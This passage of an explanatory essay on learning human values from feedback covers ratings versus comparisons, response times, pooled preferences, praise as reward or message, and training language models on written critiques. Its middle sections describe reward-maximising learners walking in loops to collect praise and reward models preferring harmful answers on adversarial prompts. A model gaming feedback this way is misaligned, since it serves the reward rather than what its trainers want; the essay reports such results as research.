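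Some preferences are also easier to express as a price than others. A user who thinks an assistant should never lie to the bereaved may have no sensible way to say what honesty is worth to her in dollars.

The labelers in the study stated prices but did not pay them. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues to support the view that stated and real payments are not very different. If the labelers all overstated their prices by the same factor, it would do no harm because the method rescales the prices, but overstating more for improvements that sound worthy, such as safety, than for ones they would enjoy would be a problem. Checking for this would require some real payments. Several labelers also judged a small separate set, and their answers matched about 67% of the time.

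### The case for comparisons

Casper and colleagues note that people often don't know how to turn quality into a score, and that scoring takes more effort than comparing. People also use scales differently, and the order in which they see examples affects their scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, add that a person's scoring biases may change over time. Comparisons avoid many of these problems. If one teacher marks harshly and another generously, a 6 from the first may mean the same as an 8 from the second, but they may still agree on which essay is better.

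Anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison by seeing which is higher, so ratings might seem at least as informative as comparisons. Shah and colleagues tested this in seven experiments with 100 people each. They randomly assigned each person to either give numbers or compare items in pairs, then converted the numbers into comparisons.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
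| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

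Comparing was faster and more accurate than rating in every experiment. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one, so converting their ratings into comparisons doesn't produce the comparisons they would have made. The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their "errors" are how often people disagreed with each other. These tasks are the most like judging a letter, and the advantage of comparing was small in both.

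Shah and colleagues also analysed how to get the best estimates from a fixed number of judgments, and found that comparisons give better estimates than ratings only if they are sufficiently less noisy. They advise developers to try both methods first on a few items with known answers. This is good advice for estimating distances between cities, but it is of little use for values because nobody knows the right answers to check against.

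Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts use both methods in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and compared them in pairs on the same qualities. The experts agreed more when comparing (0.795) than when rating (0.697), on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The advantage of comparing tended to be larger for the more subjective qualities, contrary to what the tagline experiment might suggest. The experts made about twelve comparisons for every rating, but the advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgments.

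Zhao and colleagues still needed the ratings because comparisons alone could not show whether the best landscape was better than the best flower painting. They used the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to fix the scale, and used the comparisons to determine the order. Without those paintings as fixed points, two standard ways of turning comparisons into scores produced considerably different scores.

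*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a similar advantage for comparisons in speed and agreement, though with only eight participants.

Comparisons are also unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 repeats. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". People's rough descriptions of how strongly they prefer an answer therefore give some indication of which choices will last.

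Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that ratings and comparisons often lead to different conclusions about the same answers. They collected scores from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for 500 pairs of answers, and the two methods gave the same result for only 41% of pairs. Most of the mismatches were mild, with one method producing a tie and the other a winner (45% of all pairs). The methods picked opposite winners in the remaining 14% of pairs, about a third of those where both picked a winner.

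Bansal and colleagues had 13 people give the ratings and a different 13 make the comparisons, so some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people, although Zhao and colleagues cite it as a conflict within the same annotators. Even within the comparison group, an annotator's choice matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting a tie on just one side as half a match.

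Whether people rated or compared answers also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a language model. When people compared the answers, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated them, the model trained on comparisons improved it by about 4 points and the one trained on ratings by about 5. A developer who trains and tests with the same kind of feedback may therefore overestimate how much the system has improved.

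### Response time as a clue to strength

Timing people's choices is an easier way to estimate the strength of their preferences. Psychologists often model a choice as a *drift-diffusion* process, in which evidence for the two options builds up unevenly until one is far enough ahead. The more a person prefers one option, the sooner she tends to decide. According to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), timing adds useful information when preferences are strong. A person with a strong preference makes the same choice nearly every time, so her choices alone can't distinguish it from an even stronger one.

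Timing is also easy to misread. A user may take a long time to choose between two condolence letters because the letters are long or because the phone rang. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) offers a training method that tolerates small errors in the model of how timing relates to preference, but interruptions such as phone calls may cause larger errors.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that relies on timing as little as possible. It groups the comparisons by annotator, because some people are slower than others. It then ranks each person's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to faster choices. In simulations, the method needed 61–83% as much data as ordinary Bradley–Terry training to learn preference strengths equally well.

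Response times did not help on real data from MultiPref, a dataset of 227 crowdworkers' choices between chatbot answers, even when the team also grouped the comparisons by length. The team suspects that the workers' other tasks, such as writing justifications, obscured how long they took to choose. The workers had also marked each preference as clear or slight. Using these labels raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

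Agreement among the four workers who judged each pair was the most useful clue to the strength of a preference, raising accuracy by 3.0 points. But agreement is a risky measure of strength when the comparison involves values. If four workers split evenly on a pair, they may all be indifferent or they may all feel strongly.

### Pooling many people's choices

Developers usually fit one reward model to the choices of many people. Casper and colleagues cite three language-model projects in which annotators agreed with each other or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. They warn that when preferences differ, the reward model reflects those of the majority.

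Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the pooled score ranks options by their *Borda count*, which here is an option's average probability of beating the other options. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the value of the chatbot's answer by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Mentioning it then adds 3.2 points of value for the average user but loses 80% of comparisons. The reward model therefore scores mentioning the grant about 1.39 lower than leaving it out, and the chatbot learns not to mention it.

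Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average value from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. The ranking is correct under some conditions, for instance if people's values scatter around the average independently and in the same way for every option. It can be wrong when an option matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't conclude that averages are always better, since a system that maximises the average could end up serving whoever has the most extreme preferences. Pooling also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Ratings would not remove that reason, as anyone who wants more influence over an average can give only the highest and lowest scores.

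The same team found a safety problem with training on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which annotators judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful answer for 4% of these prompts, while one trained on both halves did so for 25%. They then trained a version that learned a range of possible scores for each answer and judged the answer by the bottom of its range. This cut the rate from 25% to 13% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points.

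*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much value the average user can lose. It measures value on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that each user makes mistakes in the Bradley–Terry pattern, where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If each user supplies only one comparison, every training method has cases where the best achievable average value is at least about β/2 times what the method delivers. At β = 5 the ratio is about 2.5, so users might get only 40% of the value they could have had. For large β, the worst case for RLHF is at least twice as bad, and it can be far worse when training must also keep the model close to its starting point.

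Asking each person more questions can solve this in principle. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proved that developers can recover the average ranking if each user compares the same two models on the same task several times. How reliably a user picks the same model shows how strongly she prefers it. The number of repeats needed grows slowly as the models get closer in value, and one of the paper's methods needs only a fixed number on average. But in early 2024 Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The proof also assumes that each answer is independent, but a user who sees the same question five times in a row will probably remember what she said.

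### Richness against accuracy

The first premise of the argument for richer feedback is that richer signals carry more information about a person's values. This is true of the strength of their preferences. If the two users gave honest prices, developers would learn which of them cares more about condolence letters and which about shopping lists. But developers could also learn this from comparisons, by asking each user to choose between whole models.

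The second premise, that people can give richer signals accurately, is weaker for ratings. People who score items one at a time get the order wrong more often than people who compare them, and they agree with each other less. Prices for the difference between two answers look more promising, perhaps because the labeler still begins by comparing, but the evidence comes from five people who spent no money. If a developer asks for the choice first and the strength of the preference second, an unreliable price need not change the order. Even with a perfectly accurate price, the assistant would learn only how much worse the cheerful letter was, not whether the problem was its tone or its promise of brighter days.

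## How praise, blame and instruction should be interpreted

Suppose the assistant removes the promise of brighter days from the condolence letter, and the woman says "Good." Her reply is *evaluative feedback*, which means praise, blame, reward or punishment for something the learner has done. The assistant could treat the word as a reward to collect as often as possible, or as a message that the change was right. Either interpretation gives it a reason to remove the line. But an assistant that treats praise as a reward could also put the line back and remove it again to try to get a second "Good."

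### Praise as a reward and praise as a message

In reinforcement learning, reward is what a learner gets at one moment, while an action's long-run payoff includes all the reward that follows from it. Opening a jar of honey brings no reward in itself, but it has a long-run payoff because it lets the learner eat the honey. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that praise works best when the learner treats it as information about long-run payoff. The learner then concludes that the praised action leads to something good, even if it can't yet see what.

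The two readings lead to different predictions about what happens when the praise stops. Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If the praise is her reward, she loses that incentive as soon as he leaves the room, but if she takes it as a message that sharing is good, she still has a reason to share. Ho and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Cooke and colleagues in which children who had earned praise for eating a vegetable they disliked still ate more of it three months after the praise ended. But stickers had a lasting effect too, so the study doesn't show that the children read praise as a message.

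A learner can also use a message to judge actions that nobody has praised or blamed. Ho and colleagues imagine a mother who scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair, from which he could reach the counter and a knife. If he works out why she objected, he also learns not to climb on the counter or play with the knife. Value learning requires this kind of generalisation, but the toddler has to guess her reason correctly. He might decide instead that chairs are forbidden.

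How people interpret praise also depends on what they think the person giving it knows about them. In experiments by Meyer and others, people took praise as a good sign when they thought the teacher didn't know how able they were, but as a bad sign when they thought the teacher did. Mott and Solomon (2025) asked laypeople to predict how someone would behave after a punishment aimed either at the person or at the action. When the recipient mistook one kind for the other, participants based their predictions on the kind the recipient believed it was. The study did not observe how punished people actually behave.

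### How praise for partial progress creates loops

To find out how teachers expect their feedback to be interpreted, Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people to train virtual dogs in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). Each dog had to follow a path to a house through a three-by-three grid of garden tiles. The path ran up the left side and along the top to the house, and flowerbeds covered the other four tiles.

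In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs make one move each. They responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to treats (1). Thirty-six people gave feedback that would let a dog collect more reward than punishment by walking in a loop forever. In one loop, the dog takes three correct steps along the path and returns to the start through the flowerbeds. Praise for those three steps and for leaving the flowerbeds, minus a scolding for each of two steps among the flowers, would total 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The actual total averaged 1.2. In an earlier report of the experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found only one person whose feedback suited a dog that maximises reward.

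A loop tempts only a learner that cares about future reward. The *discount factor* γ is how much the learner values a reward one step from now, compared with the same reward immediately. Suppose a dog is one step from the house. Going in earns treats worth 1 and ends the session. Stepping back earns nothing, but stepping forward again earns praise worth 0.5, and the dog can repeat this as often as it likes. Going back and forth for ever is worth

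$$0.5\gamma + 0.5\gamma^3 + 0.5\gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{0.5\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

At γ = 0.9 this is about 2.4, so the dog never goes in. At γ = 0.5 it is 0.33, so the dog takes the treats. The owner could break the loop by scolding each step back or by rewarding only arrival at the house.

People rarely did this, even when the dog was exploiting them. In three further experiments, Ho and colleagues had 180 people per experiment train actual learning programs. Four of the six programs maximised reward. The other two used Bayes' rule to infer which behaviour the teacher wanted, so praise for a step raised the probability they assigned to every target behaviour that included it. Each person trained one program over ten sessions of at most ten steps.

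People taught both kinds of learner to stay on the path. But they were much more successful at getting the message-reading learners into the house, while the reward-maximisers tended to walk around collecting praise. People didn't reduce their praise for partial progress when this happened. In the first of these experiments, they gave slightly more of it to the reward-maximisers that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

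This is good evidence that people don't design their praise as a system of incentives, but weaker evidence about what they mean by it. In the first experiment, 15 people broadly praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. For the second group, "good" meant something like "you're allowed to be there". A learner would be right to treat their praise as a message, but would misread it if it took "good" to mean "that was the right step".

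### TAMER and COACH

The designers of early systems had to decide what a trainer's praise referred to. TAMER, the button-press system that Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, treats it as a judgment of the action. It learns to predict how much approval each action will get and chooses the one with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up the approval it could collect later, so its discount factor γ is in effect 0 and it has no incentive to repeat a loop of actions to collect more praise. This makes sense if trainers already consider an action's consequences when they press the button. But Ho and colleagues, citing later work by Knox and Stone, note that a learner this short-sighted can't usefully generalise to future actions.

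COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, treats praise as a judgment of an action relative to the learner's current behaviour. Suppose the woman values the quiet condolence letter at 7 out of 10 and the cheerful one at 2. At first the assistant writes the cheerful letter 80% of the time, so its letters average 3 and a quiet letter is 4 points better than usual. After some training it writes the quiet letter 90% of the time. The average is now 6.5, so a quiet letter is only half a point better than usual and she praises it less. She would have praised a letter worth 5 at the start but would criticise it now.

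TAMER would treat this change as inconsistency and blend the two judgments of the mediocre letter into a nearly neutral one. COACH makes an action more likely when the trainer praises it and less likely when she criticises it, and stops adjusting its behaviour when her feedback fades to nothing.

The dog experiments suggest that people's feedback falls somewhere between a fixed score for each action and a judgement relative to the dog's usual behaviour. When Ho and colleagues showed 41 people a dog that steadily improved, people praised correct steps less over time, as COACH assumes. But after seven perfect sessions they still gave about 0.4 for a correct step, whereas purely relative feedback would have fallen to zero.

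Both systems are now mainly of historical interest. The comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 avoid shifting standards because the person judges both options at the same time. In standard RLHF, the reward model usually scores a whole answer once, so the model can't earn repeated rewards by looping through partial progress. The training software also compares each score with the model's usual score, a calculation much like the one COACH relied on people to do in their heads. Loops could return if developers train assistants on long tasks by rewarding individual steps.

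### What words add to praise

A learner who hears only "good" isn't told what was good. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied what people say when they can give any feedback they like. They put 208 people in pairs, and each pair played ten games. In each game, the learner steered a robot for eight seconds, collecting coloured shapes without seeing what they were worth. The teacher, who could see the shapes' values, from −10 to 10, then sent whatever chat messages they liked.

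| Kind of feedback | Example | Share of games | What the words are about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | 63% | The shapes the robot has just collected |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | 34% | The colour or shape the teacher names |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | 6% | The shapes in the corner the teacher names |

The shares overlap because some games contained more than one kind of feedback. Teachers tended to describe the shapes first and switch to praise as the learner improved. When learners did badly on the sixth level, teachers went back to describing the shapes.

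Sumers and colleagues then wrote programs that could learn from such messages. The simplest extracts two things from each message. One is the *sentiment* ζ, a number for how positive the words are. The other is the *target* f, a list showing how much the message concerns each kind of shape. The program assumes that

$$\zeta = f \cdot w + \text{noise}$$

where w is the list of reward weights, one for each kind of shape. It starts by assuming that each weight is probably between −10 and 10, then uses Bayes' rule to shift the weights towards values that would explain the sentiment.

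Suppose the teacher writes "Blue squares are good" and the program scores the sentiment at +8. The whole score applies to blue squares, so with the paper's settings, the program's estimate of their worth rises from 0 to about 7.8, with a typical error of 0.7. Now suppose the teacher writes "Good job", also scored at +8, after the robot has collected two blue squares and two yellow circles. The program estimates the worth of each shape at about 7.7, with a typical error of 3.6. The error is larger because the teacher could have liked the squares, the circles or the combination.

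A second program, which Sumers and colleagues call "pragmatic", adds two assumptions about how people talk. The first is that a teacher who mentions something without saying whether it is good, as in "pink circles", approves of it. The second is that whatever the teacher leaves out isn't worth collecting. A third program, a small neural network, learned to predict the weights directly from the recorded games.

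Another 148 people taught the three programs live. The literal program averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic program 42.8%. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their own scores, had averaged 44.3%. In a separate test on recorded messages, the pragmatic program reached 58% when it learned only from descriptions, 50% from praise and criticism alone, and 32% from imperatives alone.

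These results support the argument for richer feedback in a simple case. Descriptions taught more than praise, and the program needed only two extra assumptions about teachers to do nearly as well as a person. But the game was small enough for the pragmatic program to recognise every relevant word from a list of colours, shapes and corners. The game also fixed in advance which features could matter, whereas learning someone's values includes finding that out.

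### Instructions against descriptions

A woman might tell an AI system "Take out the line about brighter days," which is an instruction, or "I don't want anyone to hurry the bereaved," which describes what she wants. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) found in *How to talk so AI will learn* that the better choice depends on how long the listener will have to act alone.

In one imagined scenario, a guide advises a tourist who picks one mushroom from each patch. A mushroom's value is the sum of its scores for colour (green +2, red 0, blue −2) and pattern (spots +1, plain 0, stripes −1). Each patch contains three of the nine possible combinations of colour and pattern.

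Suppose the first patch has only red mushrooms: one spotted, one plain and one striped. The instruction "Take the spotted red one" earns 1 there. In later patches it earns about 0.25 on average, because spotted red mushrooms appear in only a third of them and the tourist otherwise picks at random. The description "Green is worth 2" is useless in the first patch, where a random pick earns 0 on average. But it earns about 1.29 in each later patch, because most patches contain something green. The totals are:

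| Patches on the trip | Instruction | Description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 3.86 |

So instructions work better when the speaker supervises closely, and descriptions when the listener must handle situations the speaker can't see. People seem to know this. In the experiment, 99 participants each advised 28 tourists, choosing their words from menus. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions for tourists who would go on to others.

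This matters for value learning because a description of what the woman cares about could guide the assistant's later messages to Ruth, while an instruction to delete a line could not do so directly. But most people correcting a letter want that letter fixed, so they will probably give instructions rather than describe what they care about. Developers who want to learn users' values may therefore have to ask about future cases.

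### When the learner has the wrong idea of the teacher

The third premise of the argument for richer feedback, that the learner reads signals correctly, can fail even when the learner understands every word.

Suppose the woman reads the assistant's draft and writes only "Mention Tom by name." The assistant is unsure whether she also dislikes the promise of brighter days at the end, and gives this a 50% chance. It assumes that she has read the whole letter to correct it, and that she would point out anything she disliked 90% of the time. If she disliked the promise, there was only a 10% chance of her saying nothing about it. If she didn't dislike it, she was certain to say nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she dislikes it is now

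$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.09$$

In fact, the phone rang after she had read the first paragraph, so she sent the one correction she had. The assistant is wrong about her choice set, because she never had the option of commenting on the ending. It is also wrong about her intention, because she was making a quick fix, not reviewing the letter. As a result, it assigns a 91% probability to her not minding a line that she would hate.

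A literal assistant, which learns only from what she writes, would have stayed at 50% and might have asked her. But it would have missed useful evidence if she had read to the end. An assistant could instead allow for both possibilities. If it gives a 50% chance that she stopped after the first paragraph, its estimate that she dislikes the promise falls only to about 35%.

The mushroom study tested a similar approach. A tourist who hears "Take the spotted red one" needs to know whether the guide means this patch or the whole trip. Sumers and colleagues compared listeners that assumed a trip of one patch, assumed a trip of four, or inferred the length from the guide's choice of words. They measured how much each listener would earn per future patch, where always picking the best mushroom would earn 1.75. The listener that inferred the length earned 0.94, the two that assumed a length earned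 0.83 and 0.91, and a literal listener earned 0.79. The listener that knew the true length earned 0.93, slightly less than the one that inferred it, because people didn't choose their words exactly as the theory predicted.

### Whether a cruder reading is safer

Any model of the teacher will be partly wrong, so a learner might do better with a simpler one. Sumers and colleagues cite 2020 work by Milli and Dragan suggesting that it is safest to assume people are not trying to teach.

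Some of the dog experiments support this. The first of the two message-reading programs that Ho and colleagues tested treated all 2,592 possible target behaviours as equally likely. The second considered only the 398 that would be best if each tile were worth +1, 0 or −1 in itself. When people praised a dog for walking along the path, the second program tended to conclude that the path tiles themselves were valuable, and people had to teach it that only the house was valuable. It eventually learned the task, but people had more success with the first program in all three experiments.

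*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) provides stronger support. About 750 people trained virtual dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at one end. Each dog started next to the door but had to learn to head for it from every tile, so the trainer first had to drive the dog away from the door. People successfully trained 47–51% of the dogs that ignored future reward, but only 22–25% of those that valued it highly (γ = 0.9). Simple dogs that read feedback as a message did little better than the far-sighted ones, at 26–33%.

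Chuang and colleagues also showed that these message-reading programs are mathematically equivalent to reward learners that ignore the future and add up or average all past feedback. This complicates the lesson of the loops, because much of the message-reader's advantage in the earlier experiments may have come from ignoring the future, as TAMER already did, rather than understanding the teacher. The most teachable dogs in the newer experiment also gave 90% of the weight to the latest feedback, which probably helped because trainers had to reverse what they had first taught.

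With language, by contrast, the evidence favors a pragmatic reading. The pragmatic program beat the literal one by about eight points in the shapes game, and in the mushroom study even the listeners with a fixed and often wrong idea of the trip beat the literal listener. Words carry more information than a number between −1 and 1, so a literal reading loses more of it. However, the pragmatic learners in both studies were tuned to how people behave in these tasks, and in the mushroom study they were tuned on the same 2,772 messages used to compare the learners. A literal reading would be most likely to do better with people whose habits the designers had not anticipated, such as a user who stops reading halfway through a letter.

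## Training language models on written critiques

The programs that Sumers and colleagues tested could learn from sentences only if they were about coloured shapes. A large language model can read almost any comment. If the woman writes "Mention Tom by name, and don't promise Ruth it will get easier," a current assistant will usually fix the letter. But the comment doesn't change the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, so the assistant may promise brighter days again in the next person's condolence letter. Several training methods from 2025 and 2026 try to build what such comments teach into the weights, so that first drafts improve and nobody has to make the same comment twice.

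### Why pass or fail teaches slowly

Developers usually train models on mathematics and code with an automatic check that returns pass or fail. In a popular method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same problem several times, say eight. Each attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training compares each score with the group's average. If only one of the eight passes, the average is 0.125, so the successful attempt gets a mark of +0.875 and each failed one gets −0.125.

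The mark applies to the whole attempt. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and GRPO makes every token of a successful attempt more likely and every token of a failed one less likely. A program with 300 good tokens and one bad one gets the same mark on all 301 tokens. If all eight attempts fail, every mark is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails all eight attempts 92% of the time. At that success rate, a pass-or-fail result carries only about 0.08 bits of information on average.

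A critique can supply information that a mark leaves out. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n, and receives the comment "Don't include n." From this comment, the model can infer which requirement the function breaks and that removing the "+ 1" would fix it. The comment also clarifies what the user wants, since most people would read the original request as including n.

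Most of the information in a written comment is lost if developers convert it into a score. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that one critic might call an answer correct but redundant, another might call an answer compact but full of typos, and both comments could become a score of 0.8.

### Using the critique as a label

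Luo and colleagues keep the comment whole and use it as a label for the answer. Their *feedback-conditional policy* learns to write the kind of answer that would receive a given comment:

1. The model answers many questions, and a critic comments on each answer.
2. Training puts the comment in front of the question and teaches the model to reproduce the answer that received it. Bad answers are useful too, because they carry bad comments.
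3. The model then answers new questions with praise placed in front of them, as if the praise had already arrived.
4. The critic comments on these new answers, and training repeats with the comments they actually received.

In effect, the model applies Bayes' rule to its own answers. Suppose it writes the cheerful condolence letter 80% of the time and the quiet one 20% of the time. The woman would call the quiet letter "gentle and honest" 90% of the time and the cheerful one 5%. Among the letters she describes this way, the share of quiet ones is 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 82%. A model that has learned this will write the quiet letter 82% of the time when "gentle and honest" precedes the request. It can't produce a letter that it never wrote, which is one reason for the fourth step.

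Luo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 27.0% before training, 28.8% after the first two steps and 38.7% after the fourth. Training the model on its own correct answers raised accuracy to 30.4%, and GRPO raised it to 38.4%. GRPO used scores from GPT-5-nano, which also wrote the comments, so this is a fairly direct comparison of comments and scores from the same source, and they were about equally effective.

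The model learned what the comments meant. On one benchmark it got 68.5% of answers right after praise and 17.1% after a comment calling the answer incoherent and incomplete. Comments that mentioned superfluous code made it write more code. But in the fourth step, short answers received comments that called them concise, and training on those comments made the answers shorter still. The process became unstable until Luo and colleagues removed comments about length.

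Luo and colleagues also had GPT-5-nano imitate two kinds of critic. Comments in the style of an ordinary user, such as "I have no idea what you were trying to say", led to 32.8% accuracy, compared with 35.3% for comments in the style of a professional reviewer. This suggests that models can still learn a good deal from rough comments. The experiment relied on some scores and answer-checking, although Luo and colleagues present the method as free of both. They started with one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem, and used the critic's scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

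### Carrying a revision back to the first attempt

Another approach is to let the model answer, show it a critique, let it answer again and reward both answers. This *multi-turn* training mostly improves the second answer. Rewarding a good second answer makes the model more likely to give it when shown both the question and the critique, but does little to make the model more likely to give it when shown only the question, which is all a new user provides.

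Song and colleagues measured the problem in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. On puzzles about working out who is lying, multi-turn training raised first-attempt accuracy to 35%, compared with 37% for GRPO without critiques. On shortest-path puzzles, both reached 38%. The one large exception was a puzzle about grids of zeros and ones, where multi-turn training reached 95% and GRPO reached 12.5%.

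They proposed two remedies. The first is *self-distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate a teacher that is the same model after it has read the critique. Training makes the model more likely to give the revised answer when it sees only the original question. The size of the adjustment depends on how much better the revision scores than the model's average first attempt. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, and all eight are right after critiques. Each revision scores 1 against a first-attempt average of 0.25, a difference of +0.75. If training compared the revisions with each other, as multi-turn GRPO does, every difference would be zero even though the critiques had worked perfectly.

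The other remedy is *feedback modelling*, in which the model also learns to predict the critique. To predict "You assumed that Anna was lying without checking Ben's statement," it has to represent what went wrong, even in a batch where every attempt failed. It can also criticise its own drafts later, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

| First attempts on | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
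| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liar puzzles | 6% | 37% | 80% | 88% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 38% | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Stories (LitBench, out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Mixed writing (WritingBench, out of 10) | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

The gains were large on puzzles and modest on mathematics. Writing stories is closer to writing a condolence letter than either of those tasks is, but language models, rather than people, wrote the critiques and gave the scores.

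Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence that gave only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse, so the content of the critiques mattered. It's harder to say whether their form mattered too, or only the knowledge behind them. The critic had 235 billion parameters and the learner 8 billion, so a critique could pass on reasoning beyond the learner's ability. A person correcting a more capable assistant doesn't have this advantage, except in knowing what she wants.

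### How a model can teach itself

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from Hübotter and colleagues, trains a model on feedback without needing a revised answer. The model writes an answer and receives feedback on it. The same model then processes the answer again with the feedback in its context and computes the probability of every possible next token at each point. Training moves the probabilities the model gives without the feedback towards those it gives with it.

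Write x for the question, y for the answer, f for the feedback, and π for the model's probabilities. At token t, the model has already written the earlier tokens, $y_{<t}$. SDPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The left term is the *student*, which is given only the question, and the right term is the *self-teacher*, which is also given the feedback. Each training step holds the self-teacher fixed, because otherwise the two could be made to match by ignoring the feedback.

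This gives each token its own mark, the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. Suppose the student gives "+ 1" a probability of 0.9, and the self-teacher, after seeing "Don't include n," gives it 0.1. The mark is ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. The tokens that define the function are as likely as before, so their marks are near zero. Similarly, the comment about Ruth should lower the probability of "brighter days" without changing the probability of the sentence about Tom's garden.

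The main test used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. Qwen3-8B, another small open model, solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many attempts. Hübotter and colleagues then tested whether the advantage came from the feedback or from marking each token separately, by giving every token in an answer the average mark for that answer. This version still beat GRPO, but by less, so the feedback and the separate marks both helped.

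SDPO can learn from failures, so training can begin before the model's first success. On nine problems that the model almost never solved, Hübotter and colleagues allowed up to 2,750 attempts. SDPO found a solution in 53% of runs, compared with 42% for repeated guessing and 36% for keeping the feedback in the conversation without training.

SDPO depends on the model interpreting the feedback correctly, which is the third premise of the argument for richer feedback. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and one model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. This suggests that models better at interpreting feedback gain more from it. SDPO has no separate check on the interpretation, so if a model took "Don't include n" to mean that the function should not use the variable n, it would train itself to write a function that ignored its input.

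### Which critiques teach most

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, kept the training method nearly constant and varied what the self-teacher received. The learner was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, working on hard mathematics problems. The self-teacher received either a correct reference solution or a *step-aligned critique*, in which a larger model copied the correct steps of the learner's solution word for word and rewrote the wrong ones. A third group of runs used GRPO with pass-or-fail feedback.

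| Training signal | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass or fail (GRPO) | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Step-aligned critique | 35.8% | 56.7% |

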